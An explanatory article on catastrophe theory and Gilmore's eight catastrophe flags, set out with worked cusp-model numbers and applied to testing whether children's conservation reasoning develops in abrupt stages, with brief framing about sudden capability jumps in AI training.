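# Catastrophe flags: testing whether development really jumps, in children and in AI systems

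## The cusp model and the eight catastrophe flags

Catastrophe flags are eight observable signs that a system is at or near a switch between stable states. The physicist Robert Gilmore listed them in 1981 in a textbook on catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. ("Catastrophe" here means only a jump, which may well be an improvement.) Developmental psychologists took up Gilmore's list in 1992 to test whether children's thinking develops in stages. The same question has since come up for AI systems, whose scores on a task sometimes rise sharply over a short stretch of training or from one model to a larger one.

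Suppose a girl gets two out of ten items right on a reasoning test in March and nine out of ten in May. She may have switched from one stable way of answering to another, with nothing stable in between. Or she may have had a single way of answering that improved quickly. Psychologists call this second process acceleration, a fast but smooth change with one stable state throughout. A plot of her scores over time will not show which of the two happened. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) drew the two curves side by side and acknowledged that they may be hard to tell apart in noisy data. They proposed looking instead for other behavior that a system with two stable states should show.

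### From Piaget to Gilmore

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget claimed that a child's thinking stays organised in one way for years at a time, then changes to a different organisation. The best-studied change is from what he called preoperational to concrete operational thought, in the early school years, when a child comes to see, for example, that pouring juice into a narrower glass leaves the amount unchanged. Piaget's group in Geneva offered five criteria for a stage, including an invariant order and an integrated cognitive structure, and all five drew heavy criticism. Other researchers studied the change between stages, looking for two peaks in the distribution of scores, spurts, and wavering answers. According to van der Maas and Molenaar, studies had found each of these signs but had seldom looked for several at once, and no formal theory explained why the signs should occur together.

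*The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) starts the history of catastrophe theory with Henri Poincaré, who asked in the 1880s whether a small disturbance leaves the solar system behaving much as before. In a 1955 paper, Hassler Whitney described the two shapes that matter most, the fold and the cusp. He proved that they are the only singularities of smooth maps from one plane surface to another that survive small perturbations. The French mathematician René Thom extended the classification and published it in 1972 as a general theory of form. His central result is that structurally stable jumps come in seven basic shapes in systems with up to four control variables, which are the continuously changing conditions that drive the system's behaviour. E. C. Zeeman of Warwick University coined the name "catastrophe theory" and used the shapes to model heartbeats,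 stock market crashes and prison riots.

Zeeman's best-known model, described in his 1976 *Scientific American* article *Catastrophe Theory*, concerns a dog. He took from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz the idea that rage and fear govern a dog's aggression, and that an observer can read rage from how far its mouth opens and fear from how flat its ears lie. Rage alone leads to attack, and fear alone to flight. Zeeman argued that when a dog feels both, the drives do not cancel out, and neutral behaviour is the least likely outcome. The dog will attack or run, depending on its recent history. An attacking dog that grows more afraid keeps attacking for a while, then suddenly flees, and a cowering dog that grows angrier likewise keeps cowering for a while before it suddenly attacks.

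To fit such a model to data, researchers must identify and measure its control variables. That is at least conceivable for a dog, but van der Maas and Molenaar found no agreement on what the control variables are for a child's reasoning, though short-term memory and cognitive capacity were among the candidates. Two earlier catastrophe models of cognitive development, by Donald Saari in 1977 and P. F. W. Preece in 1980, disagreed on which control variables to use, and nobody had tested either model. Gilmore's flags make it possible to look for a catastrophe without first settling this question. They are observable signs of a system near a catastrophe, which he derived from the mathematics, and most of them require measuring only the behaviour variable, that is, the outcome.

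### The cusp, with numbers

The cusp model is the simplest catastrophe model with two control variables. In the notation of van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, X is the behaviour variable, a and b are the control variables, and the system has the potential

V = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX.

The model can be pictured as a ball in a landscape whose height at each X is V. The ball rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, and a change in a or b reshapes the landscape. Jones (1975), in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, told ecologists that V could stand for an energy, a cost or (with its sign reversed) a probability, and that the modeller doesn't need to know which. The theory does require that the behaviour settles quickly while the control variables change slowly.

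The ball rests where the slope of V is zero:

X³ − aX − b = 0.

This cubic usually has either one real solution or three. Where it has three, the outer two are valleys and the middle one is the top of the ridge between them. The system then has two stable states under the same conditions, which is what bistability means, and the range of control values where this holds is the bifurcation set. At the edge of that range a valley and the ridge merge, so the curvature of V, which is 3X² − a, vanishes together with the slope. That gives X² = a/3, and putting this back into the cubic gives

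4a³ = 27b².

These are the fold lines. They exist only for positive a, and they meet at a point called the cusp, where a = 0 and b = 0. The control b is usually called the normal variable, and a is called the splitting variable because raising it moves the two states further apart. Zeeman's dog has the same geometry with the axes turned by 45 degrees, so a corresponds roughly to rage plus fear, and b to rage minus fear.

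When a is 3, the fold lines lie at b = −2 and b = 2, and two stable states exist between them. At b = 0, these are X = −1.73 and X = 1.73. An ordinary regression, straight or curved, cannot predict both states because it treats X as a function of a and b, which gives only one value of X for each pair. Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that building a step into the regression by hand merely describes the jump. In the cusp model, the jump follows from an equation that is smooth everywhere.

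The same equation can also produce the rival explanation, steep but continuous change. When a = −0.1, the system has a single stable state for every value of b, but X climbs very steeply as b passes zero. The slope of X against b is 10 at b = 0 and only about 0.3 at b = ±1.1. Anyone who sampled that curve at intervals, with some measurement error, could easily mistake it for a jump.

### Eight flags from one equation

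When a = 3 and b = −2, the state is in the lower valley at X = −2. As b rises by four units to 2, X rises gradually by only one unit to −1, where the lower valley disappears. The smallest further increase in b then moves X three units to the only valley left, at X = 2. This is the sudden jump, a large change in behaviour caused by a small change in a control variable.

When b is then lowered, the state does not retrace its path. It slides from 2 to 1 as b falls to −2, then drops suddenly from 1 to −2. The theory uses the term hysteresis for jumps that happen at different control values depending on whether the control is rising or falling. Zeeman built a tabletop version from a cardboard disk on a pivot and two rubber bands. The experimenter moves the free end of one band across the board, and the disk swings over when the end reaches a certain line. On the way back, the end has to pass that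 line and reach a different one before the disk swings again.

If we test a large group of individuals who all have a = 3, with b spread between −2 and 2, and some start low and others high, their scores cluster between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2. This two-peaked distribution is the flag called bimodality. The gap between the peaks is another flag, inaccessibility, which means that there are no stable intermediate states. Whatever the value of b, any equilibrium between −1 and 1 is a ridge top, because the curvature 3X² − 3 is negative there, and the slightest disturbance rolls the ball off it.

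Divergence requires a change in a. Two systems with a = −3, one with b = 0.01 and the other with b = −0.01, have nearly the same state, about 0.003 and −0.003. If a rises to 3 in both while b stays fixed, the first system follows the upper valley to about 1.73 and the second follows the lower one to about −1.73. The difference between them grows from less than 0.01 to nearly 3.5. The size of the jumps also grows with a. It equals √(3a), which is 1.5 at a = 0.75 and 3 at a = 3. Van der Maas and Molenaar saw a possible counterpart in work by the psychologist Kurt Fischer, whose group had argued that spurts in development show up only when children work under the best possible test conditions. Good conditions would then correspond to a high a.

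The remaining flags concern how the system responds to a disturbance. Suppose the state moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so that dX/dt = −V′(X). If a small push moves the ball up the side of its valley, the displacement decays at the rate 3X² − a. On the lower branch, with a = 3, that rate changes as follows.

| b | Lower stable state X | Recovery rate | Recovery time relative to b = 0 |
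|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.38 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.35 | 17 |

This lengthening of the recovery as the jump approaches is called critical slowing down, and most of it happens just before the jump. A researcher testing halfway to the edge, at b = 1, would have to detect a recovery only one and a half times as long as before.

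The same shrinking recovery rate produces two more signs. The first is divergence of linear response, an unusually large reaction to a small disturbance. A small, lasting change in b shifts X by roughly the size of the change divided by the recovery rate, so a change of 0.01 moves X by about 0.002 at b = 0 and by about 0.009 at b = 1.9. The second is anomalous variance. If weak random shocks constantly hit the system, the variance of X is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it is also about five times as large at b = 1.9 as at b = 0. Van der Maas and Molenaar take from Gilmore two forms of anomalous variance that a psychologist might see: correlations between different measures of the behaviour drop, and a newly formed second state adds its own spread, as when a child wavers between old and new answers.

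The sudden jump, bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence all belong to the bifurcation set. Critical slowing down, divergence of linear response and anomalous variance can also appear outside it, so the 1992 article treats them as the only possible predictors of a transition. In the worked example, however, when b rises past −2 and the system enters the bifurcation set, the recovery rate in the lower valley is 9, higher than at any later point before the jump. Small fluctuations around the lower state therefore do not reveal that a second state now exists. The slowing comes at the far edge of the set, just before the jump. Outside the set, it appears close to the cusp point. With b = 0 and a < 0, the recovery rate equals −a, so it falls from 3 at a = −3 to 0.1 at a = −0.1.

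### The delay and Maxwell conventions

All of this assumed that the ball stays in its valley until the valley disappears, a rule Gilmore calls the delay convention. Under the opposite rule, the Maxwell convention, the system moves at once to the deepest valley. With a = 3, the two valleys are equally deep at b = 0, so under this rule the system jumps at b = 0 in both directions, and the four-unit gap between the upward and downward jumps disappears. Only the delay convention gives full hysteresis. The two rules are the ends of a continuous scale, and van der Maas and Molenaar leave it to experiment to determine where a given system lies.

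Noise affects when the jump happens. The ridge stands 2.25 above the lower valley at b = 0, 0.78 above it at b = 1 and only 0.024 above it at b = 1.9. A shock far too weak to matter in the middle of the range will therefore carry the ball over the ridge near the edge, and the jump comes early. According to the 1995 chapter, the distance between the two jumps should depend on how much disturbance there is in the system. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015), in *Cusps and butterflies*, a paper on reefs and rocky shores, go further and warn that in noisy systems hysteresis and divergence may not occur at all. In the divergence example above, the two systems started less than 0.01 apart, so random shocks larger than that, arriving while a passes zero, would decide which valley each of them ended up in.

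Failing to find hysteresis therefore does not show that there is only one stable state. The 1992 article allows for this by arguing that anyone who observes one flag in a genuine transition should expect all the others "except hysteresis".

### How much each flag proves

In their 1995 chapter, van der Maas and Molenaar ranked the flags by what they rule out. For research on conservation (the juice-pouring problem), they count the sudden jump and bimodality as necessary but not sufficient. A real switch must show both, but an acceleration can too, since a steep enough curve looks like a jump and leaves few individuals in the middle at any one moment. They call hysteresis and divergence "certainly unique" to catastrophe models. Inaccessibility also counts as unique, although in practice researchers test it together with bimodality. Anomalous variance ranks high because rival mathematical models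 of development do not predict it. They are more tentative about critical slowing down and divergence of linear response, which "seem to be unique too". They treat every flag except the jump and bimodality as both necessary and sufficient, but add that any such ranking holds only against particular alternative models.

The low rank of the jump and of bimodality seems right, but the claims made for the disturbance flags are weaker. According to Petraitis and Dudgeon, critical slowing down also occurs in systems whose state shifts smoothly past a threshold, and the cusp equation supports this. Along the smooth path at a = −0.1, the recovery rate falls from 3.1 at b = −1.1 to 0.1 at b = 0, then climbs again. This is a thirtyfold slowing, although the system has only one stable state throughout. The response to a nudge and the variance under weak noise depend on the same rate, so they increase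 as it falls. None of these three flags, found alone, therefore rules out an acceleration.

The 1995 chapter calls hysteresis necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the 1992 exemption and with the effects of noise. Whether hysteresis is sufficient depends on how strictly it is defined. Jones described it as a delayed response to a changing stimulus, and a sluggish system with a single state fits that description whenever conditions change faster than it can follow. The loop in such a system closes if the experimenter changes conditions more slowly. In the cusp model under the delay convention, the jumps stay at b = −2 and b = 2 however slowly b changes. A loop is therefore strong evidence once someone has shown that it survives a slow sweep.

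Hysteresis and divergence, the most telling flags, are also the hardest to test, because researchers must know a control variable and change it. The other six require only data on the behaviour. Van der Maas and Molenaar advised researchers to find as many flags as possible. They regarded all eight appearing together as the most convincing case, supported in part by statistical tests for the weaker flags.

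### Time, and the word "transition"

Van der Maas and Molenaar rule out putting age on the b axis of the cusp model, although developmental data nearly always come as scores against age. Time has no axis in the model. It enters through the path that the control variables take and the speed at which they move along it. Age causes nothing itself; it stands in for whatever grows with it, such as memory capacity. Age also cannot run backwards, so an experiment with age as the control variable could not enter the bifurcation set from the other side to test for hysteresis. Both arguments apply equally to the training time of a neural network. In 1975, Jones had used a looser definition of a discontinuity, as a large change in behaviour that goes with a small change in some other variable, "including time". Under that definition, any sufficiently fast acceleration counts as a discontinuity.

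The control variables must also change continuously. If a boy moves to a new school and his score leaps, the abrupt change may be in his circumstances. The 1992 article excludes such cases, though other psychologists had accepted them. It allows the jump itself to take time, as it does when water boils.

Psychology borrowed the idea of a phase transition from the example of boiling, in which continuous heating changes water from a liquid to a gas. In the strict sense, calling a change in a child's thinking a phase transition means claiming that two distinct stable states exist and that a continuously changing condition takes the child from one to the other. Van der Maas and Molenaar also distinguish the transition from the jump. They consider a system to be in transition for as long as it stays in the bifurcation set, where it could jump, whether or not it has done so yet.

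The phrase is also used more loosely for any rapid rise. The 1992 article gives the example of Paul van Geert, who explained stage transitions in language and thought with modified versions of the Verhulst equation, the standard equation for growth under limited resources. In his models, rapid increases in the growth rate and in the resources lead to even faster growth in a skill. The models do not produce catastrophes, although van der Maas and Molenaar found an extension of the equation that could. Van Geert was describing something real, but his claim about transitions differs from van der Maas and Molenaar's, and the flags are relevant only to theirs.

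### The dispute over applied catastrophe theory

By the time psychologists took up the flags, catastrophe theory had a bad reputation. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published an attack on its applications, especially Zeeman's. Rosser sorts the criticisms of this period into three groups. The first was that the models relied too heavily on qualitative description, the second that the numbers they did use were often spurious, and the third that they rested on narrow mathematical assumptions. The theory required a potential function to exist and did not allow time as a control variable, though many modellers had used it as one, and its seven elementary catastrophes covered only some of the ways systems can change abruptly. The critics did accept applications in physics and engineering, where a modeller can derive the equations from known laws. *A critique of applied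 catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) added the most fundamental criticism, using a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman to argue that the catastrophes in such work only restate the fact that discontinuities exist.

Some of this criticism was deserved. Zeeman had modelled riots at Gartree prison in 1972 with "alienation" and "tension" as control variables. He measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as sickness plus governor's applications plus welfare visits, then read two surfaces of a cusp into a scatter of points. Rosser, who thinks economists abandoned catastrophe theory too hastily, finds most of the criticism of this study valid. But he rejects the critics' claim that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so that a local estimate never confirms a global shape. He replies that, by this argument, no one could test any nonlinear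 statistical model.

Berry (1977), in *In support of catastrophe theory*, replied to the critics in *Nature* the same year. Johnson and Lacher (1983), in *Catastrophe Theory*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, printed a longer defence by the Warwick mathematician Ian Stewart, who addressed the complaint that a dog's aggression is too complicated for a single axis. Stewart answered that, by Thom's theorem, even if a thousand variables describe the dog, some single combination of them will follow the geometry of the cusp as long as only two control variables are effectively at work. The mathematics is sound, but the condition is hard to meet, as Stewart recognised. He noted that a physicist can purify copper and hold a wire at constant temperature to discover Ohm's law, but nobody has yet isolated the variables in a dog that way. He also conceded that Thom's theorem does not cover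 every kind of sudden change, and that most catastrophe models in social science were speculation that few people had tested against data, with some exceptions, including studies of territorial fish and of the perception of ambiguous figures. Another defender, Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, called the practical results "in fact limited" and rested much of his case on the theory's philosophical importance.

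van der Maas and Molenaar chose a more modest answer. They agreed that Zeeman had never tested his models rigorously, and they offered the flags as the tests. This does meet the charge of mere restatement. Someone who says only that a score jumped has predicted nothing, but someone who says that the score will fall back at a lower value of the control than the one at which it rose, or that recovery from a disturbance will lengthen before the jump, may turn out to be wrong. By their own rule about time they also avoid one of the technical errors on Rosser's list. The assumption of a potential remains. Nobody has written down the equations that govern a child's reasoning, and the recovery rates in the worked example hold only for a system that really does roll downhill in the way described.

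Zahler and Sussmann raised another objection in 1977, this one about bimodality. They argued that attack and flight are two categories with no continuous scale between them, so the choice of measure produces the two peaks. Van der Maas and Molenaar replied that a conservation test does have a continuous scale, because it combines many items of differing difficulty. If the right-or-wrong items were independent, total scores would follow a roughly normal distribution with a single peak, so two peaks show that answers to different items are correlated. They admitted in the same article that answers can be correlated for reasons unrelated to a switch, and that fast, continuous development can also produce two peaks.

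## How smooth change can imitate the flags

Simulated data are the best place to check whether fast, continuous development can produce two peaks, because whoever writes the simulation knows whether it contains a second stable state. A simulation could include 300 children, none of whom ever has two stable states. Each child starts with two correct answers out of ten and ends with nine, and the score climbs smoothly over 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The children differ only in when the climb begins, which is spread evenly from age 6 to age 9.

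Suppose a researcher tests all of them once, at age 7.5. Half have not started to climb, and the 43% who started before age 7.3 have finished. The remaining 0.2/3, or about 7% (20 of the 300 children), started between 7.3 and 7.5 and are still climbing. The scores pile up at two and nine with hardly anyone in the middle, just as they would if bimodality and inaccessibility were real. The share in the middle depends only on how long the climb takes compared with the range of onsets. If the climb took a year and a half, half the children would be in the middle.

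The same group also appears to show anomalous variance, even though no child wavers. If we ignore the few children in the middle, the variance across the group is 49p(1 − p), where p is the share who have finished and 49 is the square of the seven-point difference. It starts at zero, rises to about 12 when half the children have finished, and falls back to zero once they all have. To detect wavering, researchers have to test the same child repeatedly.

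Repeated testing also helps show whether the two peaks come from a jump or a fast, smooth climb, provided the tests are close together. A ten-week climb produces at most one intermediate score if the child is tested every three months, but about ten if the child is tested weekly. In a smooth climb, a child who is halfway up one week will score only slightly higher the next. In the cusp model, a child between the two valleys would already be falling into one of them.

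### Counting peaks

Researchers usually test for bimodality by fitting a mixture of distributions. Van der Maas and Molenaar give the standard form as

F(X) = p N(μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − p) N(μ₂, σ₂),

where each N is a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and p is the share of people in the first group. This takes five parameters. A mixture of two binomial distributions, which suits number-correct scores, takes three. The researcher fits one component, then two, and checks whether the second improves the fit by more than chance would.

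A second component does not guarantee a second peak. Take two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation σ and means at −d and d. The curvature of the combined distribution at the midpoint has the same sign as d² − σ², so there is a dip in the middle only if d is larger than σ, that is, if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Just beyond that limit the dip is shallow. The middle is still 87% as high as the peaks at a separation of 2.5 standard deviations, and 64% as high at 3, so the dip could easily fail to show up in a small sample.

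The simulated children are far past this limit. Chance errors on ten items have a standard deviation of about one item, and the two clusters lie seven items apart. A mixture test would correctly find two groups, since some children have finished and others have not begun. But the result doesn't show whether any child could have been in either group under the same conditions.

The number of peaks also depends on the measuring scale. Hartelman and Molenaar, in *Detection of developmental transitions*, simulated a series of values x and converted each into y = x + x³. This stretches the scale without changing the order of the values or the system behind them, but the two histograms had different numbers of peaks. An ordinary test can also create peaks. Suppose ability θ follows a single bell curve centred on zero, and every item is equally hard, with a chance of success of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Once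 the standard deviation of θ exceeds √2, the expected scores have two peaks, one towards each end of the scale. This partly supports Zahler and Sussmann's complaint that the choice of measure produces the peaks. All-or-nothing scoring of AI models raises the same concern.

Hartelman and Molenaar's remedy is to count how often a series of measurements crosses each level and look for peaks in a function based on those counts. Stretching the scale does not change the number of peaks in this function. But the method needs a great many observations at short intervals, which developmental psychologists seldom have.

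### Fitting a cusp

A mixture describes the two clusters but says nothing about why there should be a gap between them. The statistician Loren Cobb built the gap into the model. He added random shocks to the ball rolling downhill, so that dX = −V′(X)dt + σdW, where dW is random noise and σ² is its variance. If the control variables stay fixed for long enough, the probability of finding the system at X settles down to

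p(X) ∝ exp(−2V(X)/σ²).

Valleys in the landscape become peaks in the distribution, and the ridge becomes the low point between them. Cobb (1981), in *Estimation Theory for the Cusp Catastrophe Model*, called this low point an "anti-prediction", a value that the model predicts the behaviour will not take. The anti-prediction weakens as noise increases. With a = 3 and b = 0, the ridge stands 2.25 above the valleys, so its probability relative to the peaks is exp(−4.5/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. That is about 1% when σ² is 1 and 32% when it is 4. Inaccessibility is therefore a matter of degree, and with enough noise, many observations can fall in a real gap.

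To fit the model, Cobb let a and b be weighted sums of the researcher's measurements, then looked for the weights that made the observed scores most probable. For his example, he used a simpler estimation method and data from a study of driving after drinking alcohol. Extroverts drove at about their usual speed, while most introverts drove either faster or slower, so introversion acted as a splitting variable. The fit used data from 37 people, after three outliers were removed.

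Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, turned Cobb's approach into a free software package. They list three guidelines from Cobb for accepting a cusp. It should fit substantially better than linear regression, the weights that matter should differ reliably from zero, and at least 10% of the cases should fall inside the bifurcation set. The comparison with a straight line is too easy to win, however. As Hartelman and Molenaar point out, a straight line also fits badly when growth is fast but smooth. The package therefore offers a tougher rival, the logistic curve

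y = 1/(1 + exp(−b/a²)),

which can be as steep as the data require but never has two stable states. (The 2024 release, which Grasman (2024) describes in *cusp*, still makes both comparisons.) Researchers compare the models on criteria such as the BIC, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better.

In a student thesis from Groningen, *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, Cernevicius (2022) tried the package on 100 cases simulated from a cusp with a lot of noise. Grasman and colleagues had run it on 50 simulated cases and on a Dutch survey about profit sharing, with political orientation and political involvement as predictors.

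| Data | Cases | BIC, linear | BIC, logistic | BIC, cusp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cusp (Grasman and colleagues) | 50 | 150.8 | 126.6 | 116.9 |
| Simulated noisy cusp (Cernevicius) | 100 | 272.5 | 277.7 | 246.7 |
| Dutch attitudes (Grasman and colleagues) | 1,387 | 4018.5 | 3985.9 | 3660.4 |

In both simulations the BIC favored the correct model. Explained variance, a more familiar measure, would have favored the wrong one in the simulation with 50 cases, where it was 0.85 for the logistic curve and 0.78 for the cusp. The survey is harder to interpret. The cusp's BIC is better by more than 300 points, but the fitted model places only 52 of the 1,387 respondents inside the bifurcation set, which is less than 4%, compared with Cobb's 10%. Most of the cusp's advantage probably comes from how it describes people for whom it predicts a single stable state.

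Both simulations started from a true cusp, so they show that the method can recognise one, but not how often it reports a cusp that isn't there. It would probably report one for the 300 simulated children. Suppose the researcher has tested them at various ages and uses age as the only predictor. The logistic curve gives one typical score for each age, with errors scattered around it, but the actual scores at age 7.5 lie around two and nine. The cusp model can put a peak at each, so it will fit much better. For a fair comparison, the researcher would also have to measure whatever makes one child start earlier than another.

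More flexible methods have a different problem. Catastrophe theory treats two systems as equivalent if a smooth change of scale turns one into the other. Hartelman and Molenaar showed that if modellers may use any such change, every finite set of points fits a cusp perfectly, even points on a straight line. Cobb avoided this by allowing only weighted sums. Hartelman and Molenaar instead proposed smoothing the data until the last sign of a second state disappears and recording how much smoothing that takes. The researcher then generates artificial data from the smoothed version, which has no second state, and checks how much smoothing the artificial data need to reach the same point.

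They tried the test on 721 answers from schoolchildren to a problem about water levels, using age as a stand-in for the missing control variable. In 87% of the artificial data sets, less smoothing was enough than in the real data, and they reported this as a probability of 0.87 that a bifurcation was present. The usual reading of such a test gives a weaker result, because about 13% of the data sets from a model without a second state needed at least as much smoothing as the real data, which is too many to pass the customary 5% threshold. Because age was the control variable, even a clear result could have come from children who develop smoothly but start at different times.

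Grasman and colleagues call any fit of the cusp model "unconvincing" without evidence from the flags and a sound theory of the underlying system. Cernevicius found that published applications in social science often failed to meet even much lower standards. Many used very small samples, although simulations by Hartelman suggest that the method needs hundreds of cases. Some compared the cusp only with a straight line, and some fitted it to measurements over time, which the package cannot handle.

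### Guastello's regression

The psychologist Stephen Guastello proposed a simpler way to fit a cusp. The downhill rule for the cusp is dX/dt = b + aX − X³. Guastello replaced the left side with the change in score between two test sessions and used ordinary regression to predict that change from the first score, its powers and the control variables. Alexander, Herbert and colleagues (1992), in *An Examination of Least-Squares Regression Modeling of Catastrophe Theory*, tested the method on computer-generated data and found that it could not adequately distinguish data generated by a catastrophe model from data with a linear relationship.

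The regression goes wrong because the change it predicts, X₂ − X₁, contains the first score, which is also one of the predictors. If X₁ and X₂ are unrelated random numbers with the same variance, their difference has twice that variance, and X₁ alone accounts for half of it. The regression then explains 50% of the variance in pure noise. Van der Maas and Molenaar mention the odd consequence that the fit improves as measurement error increases.

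Guastello replied in 1992 by showing that his method explained 55% of the variance in random numbers. Drawing on chaos theory, he concluded that the numbers really did conform to a catastrophe. Grasman and colleagues reject this as a misreading of chaos theory. They are right to reject it, because a test that finds a cusp in random numbers cannot provide evidence for one in other data.

They also object that the method counts scores on the ridge as fitting just as well as scores in the valleys, though under the cusp model the ridge should be nearly empty. GEMCAT, a rival program from 1987, has the same flaw. Of the 50 artificial cases published with it, 11 were at unstable equilibria.

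### Noise, hysteresis and divergence

Smooth processes can pass for real jumps, but noise can also make real jumps look smooth by removing hysteresis and divergence, as Petraitis and Dudgeon warned. The cusp equation shows how much noise this takes.

With a = 3, a standard approximation for the average wait until random shocks carry the ball over the ridge is

T ≈ 2π/√(V″(valley) × |V″(ridge)|) × exp(2h/σ²),

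where h is the height of the ridge above the valley. At b = 0 the wait is about 130 time units if the noise variance is 1, and about 12,000 if it is 0.5. Recovery from a small push takes only about a sixth of a unit in both cases.

Suppose an experimenter now raises b slowly from −2 to 2 over 4,000 time units and then lowers it at the same speed. With a noise variance of 0.5, the upward jump usually comes between b = 0.5 and b = 1, and the downward jump between −0.5 and −1. The loop is narrower than the full four units but still clear. With a noise variance of 1, the system crosses the ridge in both directions several times while b is near zero. Averaged over many runs, the upward and downward paths almost coincide, although the landscape has the same two valleys.

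A slow sweep rules out a sluggish response as the cause of a hysteresis loop. But if the sweep is too slow, noise pushes the system into the other state early and closes a genuine loop. The sweep has to be slow compared with the system's recovery time but fast compared with the typical wait for a random crossing, so the experimenter needs to estimate both times.

Noise obscures divergence even more easily. Without noise, b = 0.01 and b = −0.01 led to opposite valleys. With a noise variance of 1 and enough time, Cobb's density puts a system in the upper valley 52% of the time at b = 0.01 and 48% of the time at b = −0.01. A researcher would need thousands of observations to detect the difference.

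### Rising variance and slow recovery as warnings

Critical slowing down interests researchers well beyond psychology because it might warn of a collapse before it happens. Ecologists look for slower recovery itself, the rising variance that goes with it, or rising autocorrelation, which means that each measurement more closely resembles the one before.

In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed the ecological research and found some clear successes. In the laboratory, Dai and colleagues saw variance and autocorrelation rise in yeast populations near the density at which they collapse. Veraart and colleagues found that cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached a similar threshold. Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake to push it towards a sudden change, and detected warning signals there, using a neighbouring lake as a control.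 In all these cases the researchers already had good reason to expect the kind of jump that comes after slowing down.

Outside such cases, both kinds of error occur. Kéfi and colleagues modelled a grazed population that declines smoothly as grazing increases, with no second stable state. Variance and autocorrelation still rose, then fell once the steepest part of the decline had passed. Boettiger and colleagues warn that, until the two measures peak, their rise may be indistinguishable from one that leads to a jump.

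Warnings can be missed for several reasons. In a model by Schreiber, a prey population fluctuates chaotically, and its variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes it out. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated juveniles, adults and predators approaching an ordinary cusp-like jump. Variance and autocorrelation rose only in the counts of juveniles, and only when random shocks hit the juveniles alone. Neither rose when identical shocks hit all three groups. A large external shock can also push a system into another state without any warning. Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age and found no slowing down before them, although later work disputed their conclusion.

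Even where the signal exists, it may be too weak to detect. Perretti and Munch found that these indicators often fail at noise levels common in field data, and no indicator has consistently done better than the others.

The cusp model gives rough error rates for a test of increased variance. Suppose a researcher collects 11 independent scores at b = 0 and another 11 closer to the jump, then compares their variances with a standard test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. At b = 1, halfway to the jump, the variance is 1.5 times as large, and the test detects the increase only about 15% of the time. At b = 1.9, the variance is five times as large, and the test detects the increase about 79% of the time. Measurement error would lower both detection rates.

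In psychology, researchers have looked for the same signals before sudden changes such as the onset of depression. Cernevicius, citing a 2021 paper by Helmich and colleagues, reports that problems with definitions, data collection and measurement remain. Boettiger and colleagues recommend judging any such signal by plotting how often it detects a real transition against how often it raises a false alarm, at every threshold. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

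The result depends on which false alarms the researcher counts. A test that looks for a fivefold rise in variance performs well when the comparison is a system in which nothing is changing. But the variance also rises fivefold on the smooth path through the cusp model at a = −0.1, between b = −1.1 and b = −0.11. The test would raise the alarm there as often as it does before a jump, about 79% of the time. Its area under the curve for distinguishing a coming jump from a coming smooth acceleration is therefore 0.5, no better than chance, and more data would not improve it.

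## Conservation of quantity in children

Conservation is the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when only its shape or container changes. To test it, an experimenter shows a child two identical glasses, A and B, filled to the same level, then pours the contents of B into a narrower glass, C, where the liquid stands higher. The child says whether A has more, C has more, or both have the same amount. A child who understands conservation says the amounts are the same. A younger child usually picks C because its level is higher.

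Nonconservers, children who judge quantity by height, score worse than they would by guessing. A child guessing among three answers on each of six conservation items would get two right on average, and would get all six wrong only 9% of the time. A child who always picks the higher level gets all six wrong every time. Van der Maas and Molenaar cite earlier findings that very young children score at chance, four- to six-year-olds below it, and older children above it. Ignorance alone would produce guessing, so scores below chance show that nonconservers consistently use a wrong method, which could be a stable state.

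### Appearance against reasoning

Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed a cusp model for conservation, which they call preliminary. Its behaviour variable is the share of items a child judges correctly. One control variable is perceptual misleadingness, or how strongly a misleading cue, such as the height of the liquid, affects the child's judgement. The other is cognitive capacity, which might mean short-term memory or something more specific. The two controls oppose each other, like rage and fear in Zeeman's dog model, so b corresponds roughly to capacity minus misleadingness, and a to their sum.

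When misleadingness and capacity are both low, the child has no strong reason to give any particular answer, and guesses. High misleadingness with low capacity produces a nonconserver, and low misleadingness with high capacity produces a conserver. When both are high, the child is in the bifurcation set, where a wrong and a right way of answering are both stable but a mixture of the two is not. The model alone does not predict an order of development, so van der Maas and Molenaar added the assumption that misleadingness rises first, then capacity rises, and finally misleadingness falls. Under this assumption, a child starts at chance, drops below chance, passes through the bifurcation set, and then answers correctly.

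Their 1992 article also allows other routes. If misleadingness fell to zero before capacity rose, the child would pass around the cusp point and improve without any jump. One child's smooth improvement therefore cannot refute the model, and smooth improvement would seriously challenge it only if that were the usual pattern.

The two earlier catastrophe models had different aims. Saari's control variables were Piaget's assimilation (fitting new experience into existing ways of thinking) and accommodation (changing those ways of thinking to fit experience), and his behaviour variable was the child's overall level of development. Van der Maas and Molenaar object that catastrophe theory describes what happens near a single transition, so it cannot cover all of cognitive development. They also know of no test that measures assimilation or accommodation separately from the achievements they are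 meant to explain.

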